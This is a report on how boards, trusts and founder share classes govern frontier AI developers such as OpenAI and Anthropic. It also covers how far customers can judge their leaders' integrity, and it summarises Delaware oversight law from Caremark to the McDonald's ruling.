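# Board oversight at frontier AI developers, and how far customers can judge the integrity of their leaders

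## What boards are for, and what a customer needs to know

A board of directors is legally responsible for supervising a company, and it can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have boards like other large businesses. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic also have declared public missions. To protect those missions, their founders supplemented the board with a nonprofit parent at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

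Whether board oversight works matters to governments and the public. It also matters, in a more everyday way, to the businesses that pay for the models, because much of what they know about the models comes from the people selling them.

### Who controls an ordinary company

In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the executives run the business. Delaware, the US state whose law governs many of the largest American companies, sets out this arrangement in its statutes. In the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, section 141(a) places a company's business under the management or direction of its board. Section 142 leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws or the board. Section 141(k) lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove a director, in most cases without giving a reason.

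Owning shares in a company does not give someone the right to run it, as Open Casebook, an online law textbook, notes. A stockholder who thinks a product launch is reckless can vote against the directors or sell her shares, but she cannot cancel the launch.

Directors hold their power on other people's behalf, so the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its stockholders. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that loyalty also bars a director from having the company break the law to make a profit. Delaware's courts will not normally second-guess a decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board decided carefully and in good faith.

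All this assumes that the stockholders at the top of the chain and the executives at the bottom are different people, but in a controlled company they may be the same. NYSE's *Corporate Governance Standards* (2016) define a controlled company as a listed company in which one person, one group or another company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors. Such a company needs neither a majority of independent directors nor fully independent committees for nominating directors and setting executive pay, as NYSE (2021) confirmed in its guidance on the rules. Meta describes itself as a controlled company but commits to a majority-independent board in its *Corporate Governance Guidelines*. That commitment is worth having, but whoever holds most of the votes still decides who the independent directors are.

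### Why supervision is hard

The board has formal authority over the chief executive, but directors spend little time on the company and rely largely on the chief executive for what they know about it.

According to Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024), directors of public companies reported spending an average of 242 hours a year on board work, and directors of private companies 148. An undated edition of the survey gives averages of 321 and 150 hours, but those figures come from a follow-up survey that only 95 directors answered. The public-company average is therefore somewhat uncertain. The private-company average barely differs between the two editions and amounts to about three hours a week.

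The time boards spend has not grown with their duties, either. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) found that board size and the number of meetings at large American companies have hardly changed over the years. The average board in the S&P 500, an index of large listed companies, has had just under eleven members for decades. It met 7.7 times in 2024, against 8.1 times a decade earlier. Over the same period, regulators and investors added cybersecurity, climate risk and now AI to boards' existing work on strategy, pay and the accounts. When Lockheed Martin gave its governance committee responsibility for environmental and social matters in 2018, the committee continued to meet four times a year.

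Some of the directors whom Shapira and colleagues interviewed pointed out that boards also do a lot of work between formal meetings, in calls and over dinners that company filings don't record. This is a fair objection to counting meetings, and nobody has counted the informal conversations. The researchers also checked whether committees had compensated by meeting more often, and found that they hadn't.

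More hours would help only so much, because the bigger problem is where directors get their information. Delaware's statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, which is sensible because nobody could personally check every number in a large company. Directors are also supposed to read management's reports critically, but to do that they need something to compare the reports with, and the executives usually control that too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Boards Can Be Better* notes that independent directors often depend on managers for information about the managers' own performance. Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?* adds that chief executives have considerable influence over the board's agenda, so they can affect which subjects come up.

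Asking harder questions can damage a board's relationship with executives. Adams and Ferreira, two economists who study boards, quote a 2001 report in *The Economist* on a survey of British boards. According to that report, too much emphasis on monitoring creates a rift between outside directors and executives. If a director treats every report as suspect, executives may put less information in the next one.

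Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas found in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* that outside directors (those who do not come from a company's management) improved performance where information about the company was easy for outsiders to get, and reduced performance where it was hard to get. The study concerns firms' performance, not their safety or honesty, so it applies only loosely to AI developers. Still, a frontier developer seems hard for outsiders to learn about. The result of a test for dangerous capabilities means little to a director who can't judge how well the staff ran the test, and those staff work for the chief executive.

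*Are boards designed to fail?*, a 2016 review, is more pessimistic and challenges the idea that directors are well placed to monitor managers. The researchers examined almost 300 articles and identified ten barriers to monitoring. In FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight*, they suggest that shareholders and regulators may expect more than boards can deliver. This seems right about routine supervision but less clearly right about emergencies, because directors can dismiss a chief executive without knowing everything about the company, as long as somebody tells them the most important fact in time.

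### Why some developers changed the design

The people in the ordinary chain work mainly for the stockholders' financial benefit. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors of a conventional Delaware company may consider other people's interests only as far as doing so also benefits the stockholders financially. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic thought this arrangement was dangerous for a company building powerful AI, because the pursuit of profit alone could push the company to release a system before anyone knew it was safe.

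Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that a developer earns more the longer it has the best model on the market, while its safety researchers grow more confident in a model the longer they test it before launch. Somebody therefore has to be willing to spend money on each extra week of testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the magazine that markets handle many things well but AI also carries risks for people outside the transaction, including models acting autonomously, threats to national security and economic upheaval. OpenAI had acted on similar reasoning earlier, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, helped design a structure in which the directors had no duty to increase profits.

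Two legal forms are available to founders who think this way. A nonprofit corporation has no stockholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders and a stated public purpose. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity. The PBC form has some practical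 effect. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), a Delaware court held on 29 July 2026 that PBC directors who approve a change of control need not get the most money for stockholders.

"Must balance" has limited legal force, though. Israel told TIME that the PBC form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Under the same section of the statute, directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they balance, so a customer they have ignored cannot sue them for failing to strike the balance.

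OpenAI and Anthropic now both combine a PBC with a separate body that chooses all or most of its directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* objects that the founders who chose this kind of design may have restrained the wrong people. They weakened ordinary stockholders, but employees with equity and technology companies that supply both money and computing power also want profits, and a developer cannot easily do without either group. The chapter's main example is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023, which the company reversed within days under pressure from staff and Microsoft. One case can't settle the matter, but it shows why knowing who appoints the directors is not enough to establish who can overrule whom.

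### What a customer relies on

Suppose a hospital group wants to buy an AI assistant to summarise patients' notes and draft discharge letters. Before signing a contract, its doctors can test the assistant on old records and count the mistakes. This gives them good evidence about the model as it was on the day of the test, but the hospital group depends on people at the developer for much else.

The hospital depends on the developer's leaders, first, to handle patient data as promised. The contract might forbid the developer from training new models on patient notes and require it to delete them after thirty days. But the notes are on computers that the hospital does not run, so its staff cannot check whether the notes were deleted.

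The hospital also needs to hear about changes and incidents. The developer may adjust the model after the hospital has finished its tests, and an assistant that reliably included allergy warnings in discharge letters might begin to omit them. Careful doctors may notice the missing warnings, but they can't know about a data leak, or a fault that has so far harmed only another customer, until somebody tells them.

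The developer also makes claims about safety. Its staff may report, for instance, that they tested whether hidden instructions in a document could make the assistant reveal records. A hospital can repeat a little of this work, but it probably lacks the specialists or the access to the model to repeat most of it.

Finally, customers need the service to continue. A hospital that has rebuilt its discharge process around an assistant can't replace it over a weekend, and a fight over who runs the developer might interrupt the service. During the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, TIME reported, Anthropic's clients and investors asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic.

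Staff do the routine work of keeping a developer's promises, such as deleting patient notes, but leaders set the budget for that work and decide whether to disclose problems outside the company. Even a conscientious engineer who finds a leak can usually tell the hospital only what her superiors allow.

### What integrity means, and what it doesn't

For a buyer, it helps to define integrity as conduct that somebody could observe. Leaders with integrity make true statements, keep their word, and are open with people who have a right to information, such as directors, regulators, and customers whose contracts entitle them to notice. This openness does not oblige anyone to publish trade secrets.

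The hospital learns most about a developer's executives when honesty could hurt the company. Any developer's executives will announce a good test result, whether they are honest or not, so the hospital learns little about them from the announcement. It learns much more if, in the week before a big contract renewal, they tell customers about a leak that no journalist has found yet.

Integrity is different from competence, though people often confuse them. If a software fault leaves copies of a hospital's patient notes on the developer's server after the promised deletion date, that is a failure of competence. It becomes a failure of integrity when someone in charge at the developer learns about the fault and keeps quiet. The two can look identical from outside for months, which is one reason to be slow to call a broken promise a lie.

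Customers can also confuse integrity with agreement, perhaps more easily in a field where people hold strong views about how fast to go. An executive who shares all the hospital's worries about AI may still mislead it about a test, while one who openly says that his company will release models quickly and accept the risks may be entirely truthful. If the hospital dislikes that policy, it can make an informed decision to take its business elsewhere.

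Constraint is whether anyone could stop a dishonest leader. It depends on the people and rules around the leader rather than on the leader's character. A liar may behave well because the board is watchful, and a founder with unchecked power may be honest and never abuse it. For a customer, constraint and good character partly substitute for each other. If the hospital could be sure that a board would catch and remove a dishonest chief executive, it would have less need to judge the chief executive's honesty itself.

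It can't be sure, because directors can act only on what they learn, and they learn much of it from the executives they supervise. The directors have the same problem as the hospital, though they have better access. A customer therefore has to ask whether anyone can stop a frontier developer's leaders, and whether an outsider can tell if those leaders are honest.

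## What the governing documents say

At every frontier developer, someone has the legal power to stop the company's leaders. To find out who, a customer has to read documents that lawyers wrote for investors and regulators. The main ones are the certificate of incorporation, which sets the rights of each class of shares; any agreements the company has signed with a government; and the prospectus it publishes before selling shares to the public.

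Four powers matter most: appointing directors, removing them, dismissing the chief executive, and halting the release of a model. The same people don't always hold all four. At OpenAI, a committee can block a release without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace most of the company's directors but can't itself dismiss the chief executive.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its two boards

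In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns 26% of the business (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026), which would not be enough to win a shareholder vote at an ordinary company. It has control because it can appoint and remove every director, a right OpenAI confirmed in a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general.

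The memorandum settled a dispute about the nonprofit's purpose. Under earlier proposals, the nonprofit would mainly have handed out charitable grants, with little say over the business. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar at UCLA's Center for Philanthropy and Nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that the final terms offer stronger protection than those proposals did. She also warned that outsiders can hardly tell how well OpenAI's governance works, because the law doesn't require the company to publish much.

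The Foundation has no stockholders to elect its directors, so presumably the sitting directors choose new ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman, the chief executive, selected the current board. If that is right, he picked the people who can dismiss him, and he is unlikely to have picked people who were eager to do so.

Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the commercial company's board, according to Fortune. This overlap has a practical advantage because the Foundation's directors see the business from the inside and don't have to wait for reports about it. But the Foundation is supposed to check the commercial board, and directors who approved a decision on one board are poorly placed to review it on the other. Aprill worries that directors who help to run a company this valuable will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

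OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. This seems a sensible compromise, because it gives him access to the discussion without responsibility for the commercial decisions. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust in 2023.

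Fried, a critic of the structure whom Fortune interviewed, argues that the people in charge are no more constrained now than OpenAI's directors were in 2023, when they dismissed Altman. He doesn't expect the present directors to do anything rash, but he thinks a governance arrangement has to work for decades, under future directors as well. Aprill fears that directors will be too gentle with the business, and Fried that little would stop them from being reckless with it, but both could be right about different boards at different times.

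Fortune also reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Critics noticed the change, but Fried thinks it matters less than it might seem.

### Who decides whether OpenAI releases a model

OpenAI sets out its release procedure in its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards. Then the chief executive, or somebody he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The advisory group can recommend against a release but cannot forbid it.

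Under the California memorandum, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee may require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures, up to and including halting a release. Stokel-Walker notes that it may halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This is a broad power, because the committee doesn't have to prove that anybody broke a rule.

The committee can veto a release, but the chief executive doesn't need its approval to go ahead. If the committee is busy, or the chief executive's staff haven't told it about a worrying test result, it will let the model through by doing nothing.

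The power is still useful, because a committee that hears about a problem can act the same day, without first persuading the commercial board or changing that board's membership. Judging by accounts of their structures, no other frontier developer has published an equally explicit power to stop a release.

### Anthropic's Trust

In 2023, Anthropic described its Trust as an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. The company thought that being a public benefit corporation was not enough, because its directors would still answer only to stockholders. So it made the Trust a stockholder that has no financial interest in the company but can elect some of its directors.

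The Trust has seats for five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He said the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Because trustees elect their successors, that first choice may have a lasting influence.

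The Trust's power over Anthropic's board grew in stages. In late 2023, after the crisis at OpenAI, the Trust elected one of the five directors. It can now elect and remove four of the seven.

The trust's other formal right is to information. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees receive advance notice of certain board actions that may materially affect the business or the company's organisation. A merger would presumably qualify, but a model launch is less clearly covered because launching models is part of the company's normal business.

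An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even once it elected most of the directors (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reached the same conclusion from the 2026 prospectus, which lets the trustees elect and remove directors but leaves it to the directors to remove the chief executive. Anthropic also said in 2023 that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, and that the trustees would deal with extreme events and long-range questions.

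### The founders' share

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, published in late October, disclosed that the founders had given themselves a new kind of control.

Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compared the seven drafts that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator. The first draft contained no special share for founders, and the Trust's power over the board was the only unusual control. A later amendment added the Class F share, which gives the founders a fixed 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters. The company now has five classes of common stock:

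- Class A is the stock that public investors buy. Each share carries one vote and a claim on the company's profits.
- Class F is a single share that belongs to Founder LLC, an entity of the seven co-founders. It carries the 50.1% but no claim on profits.
- Class T belongs to the Trust. It lets the trustees elect and remove most of the directors, and it carries no claim on profits and no ordinary votes.
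- Class E is for employees other than the co-founders. They can use it to vote on a few special matters, and it has no economic value.
- Class N is mainly for business partners. It has no ordinary votes, but it generally turns into Class A stock when the holder sells it to an unrelated buyer.

The accounts of these classes agree on the main points. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's blog commentary on the filing, adds that Google and Amazon, two of the technology companies closest to Anthropic, receive Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote. It also reports that employees receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

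Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and the majority decides how to use the Class F share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* concluded that any four of the seven can control it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* article on insiders' holdings, each founder owns about 3.2% of the Class A stock after the offering, which carries 1.6% of the total vote. Four founders who agree therefore have the Class F share's 50.1% of the vote and about 6.4% from their own stock, or 56.5% in all, while owning roughly an eighth of the Class A stock. If the other three founders and every public investor voted against them, the opposing vote would be 43.5%.

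When all seven agree, their margin is wider. Their own stock then adds about 11% to the 50.1%, which gives them around 61%.

Legal 500 points out an unusual rule that requires Founder LLC to cast its vote in the same proportions as the other stockholders if the founders deadlock. Seven founders can't tie if they all vote yes or no, but six can, so the rule will matter more once a founder has left. In a deadlock, the founders' own stock would still make up about 22% of the deciding vote, but other investors would have a real say, which they normally lack.

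The Class F share has no expiry date. It ends when enough of the founders have gone, and the Class E shares expire with it. According to a Reuters report carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, once most of the co-founders are gone, the board divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms, with one group up for election each year. Companies once liked this arrangement because it slows hostile takeovers. An outsider who wins a vote replaces only about a third of the board and has to wait until the next year's election to replace more. Most large American companies have since moved to electing every director annually.

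The founders do not control Anthropic's board. Their 50.1% does not extend to the four seats that the Trust fills, so the Trust's directors can outvote the rest on any question the directors settle by themselves. Day to day, though, Thezvi seems right that the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave. He expects the Trust to run it after that.

### How far Anthropic uses its exemptions

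The stock exchange treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which exempts it from some of the rules on independent directors. Reuters attributed this status to the Trust's power over the board, while Legal 500 attributed it to the Class F share, which Anthropic issued just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply as soon as it listed. Either could be enough, and the exemptions are the same in both cases.

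Anthropic expects to use only one exemption, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* guide to the company's ownership. Its nominating and corporate governance committee will not be fully independent, because Daniela Amodei sits on it. She is a co-founder, the company's president, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. All members of the audit and pay committees are independent, as are most members of the board.

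Nominating committees usually propose board candidates. At Anthropic, this role probably matters most for the three seats the Trust doesn't control. Still, an executive is helping to choose people who will supervise her and her brother. The exemption allows this, and Anthropic disclosed it, so investors and customers can decide how much it matters.

In the prospectus, Anthropic also warns investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The warning might reassure customers who care about safety, but it also protects the company from lawsuits and doesn't commit anyone to making such decisions.

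### How somebody could change the Trust

The Trust's independence depends on who can rewrite its powers. This is the least settled part of Anthropic's structure, and the published accounts describe it at several stages.

In 2023 Anthropic said it expected most changes to the Trust to come by agreement between the trustees and the board, or between the trustees and the other stockholders. It also described a "failsafe" that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. The company reasoned that it might have got an experimental design wrong, and investors commonly want some way to remove people appointed to protect a company's mission.

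The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* asked how large a supermajority was needed to abolish the Trust. If the threshold was low enough, a few big investors could do it. ailabwatch, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, later found voting thresholds in the company's founding certificate. Longterm Wiki gives one of them as 85% of the voting power from late 2025 onwards, and lists an alternative route. A language model checked that site's content, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, outside investors would have had to be nearly unanimous to use the 85% route.

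Anthropic then amended the certificate in 2026. A LessWrong contributor who writes as loops examined the version in force in early October and, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), found no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. The Trust's share could be converted into ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any means of abolishing the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not made public.

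The listing brought another version of the failsafe. Thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees, acting together, overrule the Trust. Class E stock gives employees votes on a few special matters, and this may well be one of them. In 2023, stockholders in general, including outside investors who might object to a costly delay, could override the trustees. If Thezvi is right, the decisive votes would now belong to insiders, who might object to losing a leader they admire, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 without needing a formal vote.

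Stokel-Walker writes that changing the structure takes substantial agreement among several parties. According to the Reuters report, Anthropic's directors would have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose even if the Trust's share passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission. That requirement protects the wording of the purpose but not the trustees' power to choose who interprets it.

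The lawyers who helped design the Trust wrote that the company can enforce the trust agreement against the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. The lawyers did not include the general public, whose interests the Trust exists to protect.

### Who could halt a release at Anthropic

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. Its members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust elected both, so the committee is at least free of the founders. But the committee's existence does not mean that releases must go through it.

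Stokel-Walker asked Frazier who at Anthropic has the final word on releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Frazier said he didn't think he had seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus that such decisions go to the board. Without one, under ordinary company law, executives make the decision as part of running the business, and a majority of the directors can overrule them. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence" on the way to very powerful AI. A dangerous release would surely be one, but the statement doesn't oblige anyone to bring that decision to the board.

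The Trust offers slow protection to a hospital that depends on an Anthropic model. The trustees could replace directors who had allowed a reckless release, and that threat might make directors more careful. But the model would probably have been in use for weeks before the trustees replaced anyone.

### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The other large developers have simpler structures, and their founders hold the deciding votes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold stock with ten votes per share. xAI is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive. The Straits Times reported that SpaceX's recent listing concentrated power in Musk's hands, and contrasted this with Anthropic's plan to spread it among seven people.

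Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder and chief executive, and the company's charter already gives him the votes he needs. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would give stockholders new non-voting Class C shares, which a founder can sell without losing voting power. According to Legal 500, a stockholder challenged the plan in a Delaware court within days. The court could block the plan, but Zuckerberg would keep his existing votes.

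Outside stockholders at such a company can raise a concern, but they can't force the company to act on it. The Straits Times gives an example from Meta, where activist investors tried for years to bring up children's safety at annual meetings. The company pushed back, and the activists never had enough votes to win. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

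None of the three has a body like OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's Trust between the founders and the board. Their directors still have the same legal power as other directors to dismiss a chief executive or stop a product. But if a Meta director votes against Zuckerberg, he can remove her at the next election. Alphabet is somewhat different because neither of its founders, Page and Brin, is its chief executive. They could support the board in dismissing whoever holds that job without giving up anything themselves.

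| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors? | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them. | The Trust elects four of seven. The founders' 50.1% decides the other three. | Stockholders elect them, and the founders' votes decide the result. |
| Who can remove them? | The Foundation can remove any of them. | The Trust can remove its own four. The founders' vote presumably decides for the other three. | Stockholders can, if the founders agree. |
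| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The commercial company's board can. | The board can. The Trust can act only by changing directors. | The board can, but its members depend on the founders' votes. |
| Who can halt a release? | The chief executive or a delegate decides. The Safety and Security Committee can halt it. | Executives presumably decide, and the board could overrule them. | Executives presumably decide, and the board could overrule them. |

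### Counting the votes

A numerical example makes the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic clearer. Suppose Anthropic's trustees have lost confidence in the chief executive, but all seven founders want him to stay.

The trustees have to agree among themselves first. If all five seats are filled and a simple majority is enough, three trustees can act. The simple majority is an assumption, because the voting rule would be in the unpublished trust agreement, and it could well require more than that for a step this serious.

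The directors decide whether to dismiss the chief executive, which takes four votes if all seven directors vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the seats, and the founders' 50.1% lets them choose who holds the third seat outside the Trust's control. If those three directors vote against dismissal, all four of the Trust's directors must vote for it. If even one of the four disagrees, the motion fails, and the trustees would have to replace that director before another vote.

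Seven people, three trustees and four directors, have to agree to the dismissal. The founders need only one of the four directors on their side to delay it.

One of the Trust's four seats was vacant when loops described the board in early October 2026. That left six directors, so a vote to dismiss the chief executive would split three against three, and a tie is not enough to dismiss anybody. The certificate then in force also let the chief executive break ties, which would hardly affect a vote on his own dismissal but would let him win other votes on an evenly split board. The trustees would therefore have to fill the vacancy first. Thezvi describes one of the Trust's seats as "trickier" than the others. If the trustees could not fill that seat freely, they would be one vote short.

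Even a successful dismissal might not last. The former chief executive would still be a director until somebody removed him, and the founders would still have their 50.1%. If thezvi is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, they could try to change its powers and bring him back. The founders could also threaten to leave as a group, but they would lose something by leaving, since the Class F share ends once enough of them have gone.

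The OpenAI Foundation's board can change size, so take nine directors as an example. Suppose seven of them also make up the commercial company's board, and Kolter and Christiano are the two who don't vote there. Under Delaware's usual rule, a majority of the directors at a meeting with a quorum can decide. Four of the seven commercial directors could therefore dismiss Altman without involving the Foundation.

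If only three of those seven were willing to dismiss Altman, they could still do so through the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano could join them to form a majority of five out of nine. Those five could remove the unwilling directors from the commercial board and appoint replacements, who could then dismiss Altman. Kolter and Christiano could therefore decide the outcome in this example, even though OpenAI kept them off the commercial board and neither has a vote on the chief executive's job. OpenAI's bylaws might set a higher threshold, which would change the count.

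No founder at OpenAI has a special share that can outvote the Foundation. In this example, as few as four people could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, compared with seven at Anthropic, and those four would not first need the agreement of a separate group of trustees.

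## What the law requires of directors, and who can enforce it

Directors with enough votes to dismiss a chief executive or stop a release may still choose not to. Their fiduciary duty should give them a reason to act, but Delaware's courts allow directors wide discretion, and only a few people can ask a court to enforce the duty. Customers cannot, though they have other legal claims.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Meta are all Delaware companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, moved its legal home to Texas in 2024.

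### Why courts rarely overrule a board

Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision would benefit the company. A stockholder who sues can overturn this presumption by showing that most of the directors had a conflict of interest, that they were grossly negligent in informing themselves, or that they acted in bad faith. If she succeeds, the directors usually have to prove that their decision was fair to the company. If she fails, the judge will uphold any decision with a rational business purpose.

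Judges defer partly because they aren't experts in running companies. They also see a decision only after it has gone wrong, when the risk looks more obvious than it did at the time. And directors who had to pay personally for every bad outcome would avoid risks worth taking.

Suppose a developer's directors spend an afternoon reviewing test results suggesting that a new model might help criminals write malicious software. They question the staff and then vote to release the model. Criminals use it to do enormous damage, and the company's stock falls by half. A stockholder who sued the directors would almost certainly lose, because the directors informed themselves and had no conflict of interest, so the judge wouldn't consider whether their decision was wise.

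Directors rarely pay damages for carelessness. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware Code lets a company excuse its directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies do. A company can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith, so stockholders who want money from directors have to prove one of those. The courts treat the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty, so it is the main basis for suing a board that failed to notice a disaster coming.

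### The duty of oversight in five cases

The business judgment rule protects decisions. It is less help to directors who never made a decision because they weren't paying attention.

The modern duty of oversight comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Employees of Caremark, a healthcare company, had broken federal law by paying doctors to refer patients to it. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about serious problems, including lawbreaking, reaches them. To win, a plaintiff would have to prove a sustained or systematic failure, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. Allen thought this might be the hardest claim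 to win in corporate law.

In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), stockholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million because employees didn't report suspicious transactions to the government. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's test and gave plaintiffs two ways to meet it. They can prove that the directors set up no reporting system at all, or that they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Either way, the plaintiffs must prove that the directors knew they were failing in their duty. AmSouth's directors won because the bank had compliance staff who reported to the board, and the staff's mistakes did not show bad faith by the directors.

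Few plaintiffs made much progress until *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Managers had seen warnings about hygiene for years, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no food-safety committee, set no regular time to discuss food safety and did not require managers to report on it.

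Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers talked to the board about operations. The Delaware Supreme Court said this was not enough and let the suit proceed. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own way of monitoring it. After *Marchand*, a plaintiff can get past the first stage of a suit by alleging facts suggesting that the board made no real effort to monitor a risk central to the business, even if the managers had procedures for it.

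The *Boeing* case of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let stockholders' claims against the directors proceed on both grounds in *Stone*. The stockholders alleged that the board had no committee for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject. They also alleged that after the first crash the directors dealt with publicity and legal exposure but did not investigate whether the aircraft was safe. Public claims that the board had supervised safety closely hurt the directors, because Zurn thought that such claims, if false, suggested the directors knew what they should have been doing. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle.

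The rulings in the Blue Bell and Boeing cases came at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. They established what the law requires of directors, but neither case went to trial, so no court decided what these directors had done.

The *McDonald's* ruling of 2023 extended the duty of oversight to officers. Stockholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring complaints of sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and report them to their superiors or the board. A plaintiff still has to prove bad faith. Weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded once they learned of the problem.

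The *McDonald's* ruling may be the most useful of the five for anyone worried about honesty inside a developer. A head of safety or chief executive who knowingly hid a failed test from the directors could be liable under it.

### Would model safety count?

No Delaware court appears to have decided whether model safety is central enough to a company's business for the *Marchand* rule to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to argue that it isn't, since they mainly sell AI models and have made safe or beneficial AI their stated purpose. Alphabet and Meta would have a better argument because they earn most of their money from advertising. A plaintiff could answer that a model able to carry out cyberattacks by itself is dangerous enough to need the board's attention whatever else the company sells.

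A board can meet the first part of the test fairly easily by having a committee that regularly receives safety results and keeps minutes. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, propose that corporate law require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee. This seems sensible, but it would also help directors in court, because a committee that meets is evidence that they tried to oversee safety.

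Ignoring a warning is harder to define. Suppose the head of testing tells a developer's safety committee that staff skipped tests the company had publicly promised to run. If the committee asks nothing and the company then releases the model, a stockholder would have a strong claim. Her claim would be weak if the directors had asked about the missing tests and accepted a reassuring answer that turned out to be wrong. If nobody told the committee, its members could hardly have ignored a warning, although the officers who kept quiet might be liable.

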